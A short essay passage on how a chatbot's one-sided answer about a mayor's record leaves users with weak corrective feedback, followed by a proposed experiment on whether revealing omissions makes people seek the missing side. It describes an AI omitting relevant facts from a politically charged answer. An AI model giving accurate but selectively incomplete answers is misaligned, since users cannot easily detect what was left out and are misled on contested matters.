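A neighbour who disagrees with her might mention the five-year rise. The resident then learns that the chatbot left something out, but this feedback is less decisive than learning the right answer to a physics question. She still has to judge whether the omission mattered, and a supporter of the mayor may reasonably think it didn't.

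Researchers could test whether this weaker feedback is enough by giving people several accurate but one-sided answers, showing half the participants what each answer left out, and seeing who looks for the missing side of the next one.
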